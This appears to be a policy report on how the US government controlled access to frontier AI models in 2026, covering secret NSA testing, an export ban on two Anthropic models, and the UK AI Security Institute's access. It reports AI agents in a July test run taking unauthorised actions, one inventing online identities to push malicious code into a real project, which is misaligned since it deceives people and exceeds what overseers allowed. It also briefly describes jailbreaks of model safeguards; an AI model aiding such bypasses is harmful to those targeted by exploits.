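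The case for publishing at least that much became stronger in December. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He likened this to "a secret regulatory regime", but did not name the models or explain what rejection involved. The order does not authorize mandatory preclearance, so the companies may have agreed to hold the models back, or officials may have used other powers or pressured the companies informally. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, and customers waiting for a delayed model may not know that the government was involved.

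### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

CAISI used to offset some of this secrecy by publishing assessments of models. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's account. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models and share its findings inside the government.

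Security was the reported reason for the directive, which came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House did not give this reason publicly. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies. The Journal's sources also described a struggle over responsibilities, in which some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

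The report is probably accurate, although the directive itself is not public. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, took the report seriously enough to write to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Transformer stated the halt as fact in July. However, in a letter of 13 August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic representative, referred to CAISI's "latest evaluations" of Chinese models and complained that they reportedly left out content manipulation. He may have meant reports from before June, such as the 1 May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, or CAISI may have continued to publish on Chinese models. It is also unclear whether the pause ended when officials completed the framework in August.

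The security argument is stronger for some of CAISI's work than for the rest. A detailed report on an unreleased American model could show attackers what the model will soon be able to do and where its safeguards are weak. An evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model reveals much less, because anybody can download the model and test it. Budd pointed out that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in products they were considering. A halt that covered those reports would deprive the public of useful advice while protecting little sensitive information.

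### Briefings on weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026 two discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, showed how differently developers and officials can handle a sensitive result.

On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had first shown the results to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. The research included an attack that Anthropic described as theoretical, with no practical consequences for today's security systems. After publication, any specialist could check the work.

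The second discovery concerns cryptography in current use. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed it, and said it posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had "promptly reported" these to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

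According to VandeHei, the private conversations began in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. Even if they began on the last day of summer, the US government knew more than two months before the public did. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did. The briefings gave the US government a chance to influence the research itself, which no other government is known to have had.

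*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither company will publish its methods and that both plan to move their own systems to new encryption by mid-2027. This secrecy is easier to defend than the halt to CAISI's reports. The lattice attack would need a quantum computer far better than any that exists, while a published weakness in current encryption might help attackers much sooner.

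Keeping test results classified makes it harder for others to respond to them. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites use widely, without saying whether anyone had weakened them. A bank or foreign ministry deciding how fast to replace its systems, and in what order, has to take the word of the companies and officials who know.

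### What reaches other governments

Classified testing favours the home government even when a developer is willing to treat several governments equally. The NSA and the NNSA can bring their own secret data to a test. Another government's experts would normally need American permission to see the questions or the results, and the developer cannot pass on classified findings to them. An ally could build its own secret benchmark, but it would have to persuade the developer to install an unreleased model in an accredited environment abroad, under the ally's handling rules. The TRAINS taskforce reflects this national focus. Its founding members were all American agencies, even though NIST announced it just before the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes.

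The barrier also affects developers outside the United States. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that submitting a model to an American signals intelligence agency may raise security and data-sovereignty concerns in a developer's own country. A French company, for example, might have to explain to the French government why the NSA had seen its model first. Ropes & Gray thought these concerns could divide the American and foreign AI industries.

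Britain is the most likely exception. Britain and the United States have shared signals intelligence since the 1940s, now through the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, and a 1958 treaty allows them to exchange information about nuclear weapons. The cryptography case offers a rare view of this relationship. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, learned of the discovery affecting current encryption from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, was able to tell journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice research.

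However, he would not identify the algorithms, and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were still secret were "for NSA". The NCSC did not disclose when it had heard, so it could have had months of warning before the announcement or only days. The developers described briefing the US government, and Britain's knowledge depended on American officials choosing to pass it on.

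These ties therefore reduce the American advantage in receiving warnings much more clearly than the advantage in access to models. It is unclear whether GCHQ has seen the NSA's benchmark or any of its scores. AISI reportedly did not have access to Mythos 5.1 in September, and an intelligence report about a model would not have let it run any tests. The country that supplies intelligence also normally decides who else may see it, so British officials would probably have to ask Washington before giving details of the weakness to a bank or a European ally.

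## When Washington decides who else may have a model

Before 2026, American developers chose their own early users, at home and abroad. By July 2026, the press was reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI needed the White House to agree to their lists of trusted partners. The change began with an informal objection in April. In June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers, one for two weeks and the other for nearly three.

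### The spring objection

In late April, Anthropic wanted to give Mythos Preview to roughly 70 more organisations, for a total of about 120. White House officials told the company they opposed the plan, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An administration official confirmed the opposition in a report carried by The Edge Singapore. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government.

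The reports mention no legal order behind the objection, so Anthropic could probably have gone ahead. On 2 June it announced access for 150 more organisations, about twice the number officials had opposed. It is unclear whether the officials had dropped their objection or agreed to the new names.

### The June ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different protections, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The US government and Britain's AISI helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had also approved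 the release, as reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, which probably made officials take the warning more seriously.

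The two sides disagree about what happened next, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. According to David Sacks, the former AI czar, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, but did not give the facts behind this judgement.

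Anthropic shut off both models for every customer within hours but kept its other models available. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French citizen in Chicago also counted as a foreign national. Reddie suggested that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

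Daily talks followed. On Monday 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were due at that week's G7 summit in Évian, France, but the summit settled little. RUSI found that European leaders and the AI companies did not discuss the directive there, but news emerged that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to grade the severity of flaws in AI models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also reports attempts at the summit to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for selected countries.

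On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the ban, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

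The more dangerous version therefore returned first. This order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were, since they could check a hundred organisations but not the general public. The letter did not mention Fable 5, though, so Anthropic's foreign staff were now formally allowed to use the less protected version of the model but not the safer one.

Lutnick lifted the rest of the ban on 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

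| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The general public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with international partners still waiting |

International partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 even though no licence requirement remained. Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to them. A foreign government that read only the 30 June letter could have concluded that it was free to receive the model, when Anthropic was still seeking agreement in Washington.

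Anthropic also published a commitment to give designated US agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with company engineers working alongside the testers. This partly continued existing practice, since Anthropic had already been giving the US government early access for nearly two years. Still, a dispute over two released models ended with firmer American access to future ones, and none of the published commitments offers the same access to another government.

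The technical fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The original problem may not have justified a ban. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic says CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. However, Baran reported that NSA reviewers had shared Amazon's concerns, so the government's own experts may have disagreed.

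### How access can count as an export

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers most controls on civilian technology with military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations.

The regulations also cover some transfers inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa in Texas, the law treats this as an export to India, which lawyers call a "deemed export". US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but most other people do, which is why the June order applied to members of Anthropic's own staff.

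Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions and takes effect without public consultation. The Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters to block sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, but none had been as broad as this one, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*.

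Lawyers disputed whether the department had the power to send it, on four main points.

1. **Is a model controlled "technology"?** The best candidate is its weights. A Biden-era rule would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Rozenshtein suggested that some individual answers might also qualify, if they contained information necessary for making controlled hacking tools. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not single out any answers.
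2. **Does using a model "release" it?** A customer who sends a prompt never receives the weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cited advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if they already applied.
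3. **Can a rule about certain countries cover everyone?** One provision that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. He applied it to Canadians and Britons too. Mayer Brown accepted that the hacking risk had some factual basis, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground.
4. **Did the department follow the right procedure?** The other provision, on emerging technologies, comes with a process of interagency review and public notice. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed it, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

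The government's best reply on the second point is to cite distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce the model's abilities, giving access begins to resemble transferring the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* does not accept this argument, because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

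Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called it novel and uncertain. The department's authority is probably strongest over foreign employees who handle the weights and weakest over foreigners who only send prompts. Foreign testing institutes normally use a hosted connection, so whether they need a licence depends on the department's weaker authority over people who send prompts.

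A court might have settled this when Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. But Lutnick lifted the ban a week later, which left the court no active ban to stop and may have weakened the case. A developer that received a similar letter would therefore face the same uncertainty, and would probably comply first because of the criminal penalties.

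### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted limits on its next model without an export order. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked it to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman to make sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

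The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The Associated Press reported that the administration had approved the customers, in a story carried by Broadband Breakfast as *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). OpenAI did not say whether officials could veto companies on the list, or whether they removed or added any.

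OpenAI said in the same announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners", among others. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

OpenAI's cooperation may not have been entirely voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic. That is likely, but OpenAI had begun working with officials on the release before the June order, so fear was probably not its only reason for cooperating. Cooperating early also meant that OpenAI never had to take the model away from people already using it, a disruption that Anthropic's customers suffered.

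### Who approves the partner lists

In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, would need government approval for their partner lists (summarised in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which Quartz (2026) described as a centralised body with authority over which partners could join a model launch.

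A White House official told CNBC that companies take part voluntarily and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". The official's statement doesn't quite contradict the report, because approving a list of early users is different from approving a release. It is harder to reconcile with GPT-5.6, which the administration reportedly gave a "green light" on 8 July, the day before the broad launch.

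Executive Order 14409 partly supports both accounts, because it has developers and officials choose trusted partners together, but within a voluntary framework. It does not specify who decides if they disagree, and the published text gives a rejected foreign agency no way to appeal. Nolan reported that the list of trusted partners was still secret after the August meetings, so an ally may not be able to tell whether it was left out because Washington objected or because the developer never proposed it.

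### Should the home government decide?

The main argument for government control is that officials can know things about a recipient that a developer cannot. Anthropic can check that a telecoms company is real and has networks to defend, but an intelligence agency may know who else has influence over it. Semafor reported that US officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. They were reportedly referring to a South Korean telecoms provider.

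Mistakes can also be hard to reverse. A developer can close an account, but it cannot take back a list of unpatched flaws that a hostile service has already used the model to find. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the tactical work. If officials believe that something similar is about to happen with a stronger model, waiting for a full technical review could leave them too late to prevent it.

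These are good reasons to vet the recipients of a model like Mythos 5, but weaker reasons to ban every foreigner from a public product over a technique that also worked on a Chinese model anyone could download. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already asked the government to lift the restrictions.

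Much of the damage came from how unpredictable the decision was. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and reportedly received its approval, then lost the right to offer it abroad three days after launch. Lutnick published no criteria that another developer could use to avoid the same result. The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the ban. Clear criteria would have made it easier to believe that the decision was about security. Amodei accepts that the government should be able to block dangerous models, so the disagreement is largely over what evidence it needs and who can check its decision.

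Allies lost access along with adversaries. AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards, yet the ban also covered foreign nationals on its staff. The European Union lost an offer of Mythos within days of receiving it. Chatham House argued that shutting out allied governments and institutes weakens the shared evidence they would need in a crisis. The immediate harm to allies' defences was probably modest, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The harm would grow if defenders came to depend on these models.

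Controls also give customers a reason to buy elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the ban to American control of GPS. Despite decades of alliance, the possibility that Washington would deny the signal in a crisis helped persuade Europe to pay for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. Building a rival frontier model is harder, but open-weight models offer a partial substitute. In July, AISI and CAISI tested whether the Chinese model Kimi K3 could attack a simulated company network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A government that mainly wants a model nobody can switch off might accept the weaker performance.

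Combs reported in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that the State Department says protecting critical technology is compatible with alliances. It can be, if allies know in advance what they will receive and what could interrupt it, but in June they did not know.

### What to settle before promising a model abroad

A developer that wants to give a foreign government early access should settle several things with its home government before it names a date.

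The first is who can give permission. The government's testers reportedly approved Fable 5, but this did not stop the Commerce Department from intervening. An American developer should ask Commerce in writing whether a hosted connection for the foreign agency needs a licence, even if CAISI, the NSA and the White House have no objection. If it does, the developer should apply before making the announcement.

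The developer should then agree on the recipients by name, including contractors and staff of other nationalities. The June letters show why, since their exemption for approved US organisations had to mention foreign employees separately. The developer should also ask officials to raise any concerns about ownership or foreign links before the recipient gets the model, and to explain how they would add or remove a name later.

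Both sides also need to know what kind of discovery would end the access. Anthropic has proposed grading a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing safeguards, by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability because weaker models could do the same work. Officials might have scored it differently, which is a reason for both sides to agree before anyone finds a flaw on the scale, the evidence and a notice period.

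Some preparation is technical. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider controls that establish their users' nationality. Checking nationality would be intrusive and expensive for a consumer product, but it is manageable for a few hundred government testers. A developer that can separate testers by country and nationality could obey a narrow order without cutting off everyone, and could restore one ally's access on the day that ally receives an exemption.

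Finally, the developer should tell the foreign government that it cannot promise Washington won't interfere with the access. It can promise to apply for permission, give as much notice as the law allows, offer an older model as a fallback and let the agency keep its test results. It may also promise to fight an order in court, as Microsoft did for its European cloud services. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate access guarantees. For an American model, a useful guarantee would have to come from the US government as well as the company.

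## Extending access to the United Kingdom

The British government has no power to make an American company hand over an unreleased model, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested such models since 2024 with the developers' consent. In September 2026 the White House asked two of those developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own tests. It reportedly dropped the request in October, but the episode showed that AISI's access may depend on the US government as well as the developers.

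### The promise of 2023

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. "Priority" access could mean good service on a model already on sale. Sunak did not specify how early the access would be, which version of a model it would cover, or what would happen if a company changed its mind.

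The government had already set up a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding, and in November 2023 it turned the taskforce into AISI. The launch coincided with an international summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed, again voluntarily, to let governments help test their most advanced models before release.

In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament that AISI's job is to understand what the most advanced systems can do, help developers strengthen them before release, and give the government independent evidence. AISI also shares what it learns with the intelligence agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) so that they can protect critical infrastructure. Britain therefore gets some defensive value from a test even if the developer changes nothing.

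### Missing models in 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy testers in every jurisdiction, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

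AISI could address Clark's objection by hiring good engineers and building tools that made tests quick to run. Clegg's objection was harder to answer because it would apply to any second government, however competent.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed the reports, according to Computer Weekly. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access, and considered such a refusal a breach of the Bletchley agreement, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee also wanted AISI to disclose which models it had tested and whether it had asked for changes. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that the committee worried AISI might struggle to get models in future without the power to compel developers to provide them.

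In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests. Ministers have preferred discretion, which protects the developers' launch plans but also means that a company can refuse access without the public knowing. Naming the companies would have put some pressure on them and done the government little harm.

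Access improved soon after the complaints. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it had given AISI the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and that AISI had shared its results with the American institute. Usually the United States had the model and Britain received the findings. The two institutes had agreed that April to work together on testing.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

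The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both tests covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The Sonnet test also covered safeguards. The institutes did not say how many days they had for testing, so the tests are a poor guide to how much time a government should ask for.

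Each institute compared the new model with the best of several existing ones. The table gives the share of hacking tasks that each model solved. The American tasks were public, while the British set included private ones. The British results are for tasks at the level AISI called "cybersecurity apprentice".

| Model | American tasks | Best existing model | British tasks | Best existing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
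| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

The institutes disagreed both times about whether the new model was ahead. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since the American set had only 40 tasks, and Sonnet was behind by one task and o1 ahead by four. But a model may also have seen public tasks, or their solutions, during training, which cannot easily happen with private ones. From the American result alone, a developer would have thought o1 was a clear step forward in hacking, and the British result gave it a reason to doubt that.

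Both institutes found that they could routinely bypass Sonnet's built-in safeguards with jailbreaks. Other models at the time had the same weakness, so this was not a reason to single out Anthropic, but it was useful to have the finding from two teams using partly different methods.

The institutes published their Sonnet results four weeks after Sonnet's release and their o1 results 13 days after o1's. Until then, only the developers and the two governments had the results.

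### AISI's record since

Narayan (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. This figure includes tests done after release, which AISI could in principle run as an ordinary customer, so it overstates how often developers gave Britain early access.

The fixes are better evidence that the access was worth having. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI had found a large number of weaknesses that developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had dealt with before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the number of weaknesses found through early testing in the dozens. The government did not say how serious each weakness was, or how many the developers would have caught themselves.

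AISI also tested Mythos Preview and found that it could take over a simulated company network. This gave other governments an independent measure of a system they could not try themselves. In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that pace, a model released a year later would handle tasks about five times as long. Most of the newest models were improving even faster.

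By the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving AISI access to their recent core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). These are the same three companies Sunak named in 2023. Meta and xAI are not among them.

AISI can assess some models without early access. A week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing working exploits for flaws in a widely used browser component, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chose, on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20. The assessment shows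 that the two institutes were still working closely together two months before the White House intervened.

AISI has had a serious accident of its own. Between 25 and 28 July it ran 122 hacking tests with internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off. In 10 of them, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

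AISI stopped the tests, investigated and published what it found. It has since restricted internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and strengthened the sealed-off environments where the agents work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had similar accidents that summer, so AISI was not unusually careless. Still, a government that asks for a model with its protections removed has to show that it can contain the model, and this became harder for AISI after July.

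### From the June ban to the October reversal

For its first two and a half years, AISI's access depended on the developers. The US government first cut off that access with its June ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Britain sought an exemption, but the first relaxation covered only approved organisations in the United States, and international partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the ban ended.

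The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded in July that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies, MLex reported. On 8 July the Business and Trade Committee asked Narayan about American delays to Britain's access. He denied that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, and pointed out that its tests appeared in the developers' own safety documents (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). AISI had Mythos 5 by 25 July, when it ran the tests that went wrong, so the interruption lasted weeks rather than months.

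It did not last long enough to change British policy. Narayan assured the same committee that Britain had "a first look at the models well before deployment". Less than two months later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

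The British government played this down at first. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about the report in the Commons on 9 September, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, replied that AI could be a source of both risk and solutions. The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Neither answer explained why AISI had not received Mythos 5.1.

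A likely explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

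The date of the White House's request is unclear. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that the request came in late September and that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 afterwards. That order is impossible, because the model had launched on 1 September without a British test. Either the request came earlier than Kommersant reported, or Anthropic held the model back for some other reason. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to international partners, which suggests that officials were already involved.

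The request may also have affected models other than Mythos 5.1. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) treated the news as applying to these releases and counted it as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Neither company confirmed this.

A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the models went to partners, and the developers were American companies. The official added that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

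The security reason is partly convincing, but it does not explain why British tests had to wait. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, every additional copy or connection is another way for it to leak, and American agencies would like to fix their own systems first. AISI, however, exists to find the same dangers and report them to the developer. The two institutes had tested Sonnet and o1 in the same period without any reported leak.

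The claim about policy is also hard to reconcile with the record. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch, while US agencies were also testing them. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra would fit the policy only if the Americans had finished first. The official may have been describing a new rule as an old one, or describing a rule that officials had not enforced.

President Trump's own objection was broader. According to Kommersant, he had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. If that was the real reason, finishing the American tests sooner would not have satisfied him.

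How much a hold like this affects Britain depends on how long after the American tests the model launches. Suppose a developer gives US agencies a model on 1 March and they take 30 days to test it. If the general launch is on 14 April, AISI can receive the model on 31 March and still have two weeks with it before launch. If the launch is on 31 March, AISI has no time before launch, even though the White House asked only for a delay. A foreign government that agrees to go second should therefore ask for a minimum number of days before launch, because a promise of access after the American tests could otherwise give it no early access at all.

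On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give the British government early access to their models without going against the administration. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

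Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access was restored, but this is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the hold itself may have been longer. The reversal removed an obstacle but did not oblige any company to send AISI a model, and the White House published no rule against repeating the request.

### The November models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, four weeks after the reported reversal. It is unclear whether AISI tested either model first. There would have been time for a short test, but Washington's permission does not show that one took place, and the government refuses to comment on individual models.

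The best place to look for evidence of early access is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model. A useful entry would give the dates of AISI's test, the version it received and whether the safeguards were on. "External testers" credited in a card could be a private company. If a card does not mention AISI, the institute may have been refused the model, been too busy to test it, or tested it without being credited.

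AISI evidently remains well informed. On 29 November it wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The prime minister read out parts of the letter in an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). AISI could have reached these views from older models, published research and conversations with the companies, so the letter is weak evidence about its access in November.

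### What earned Britain its place

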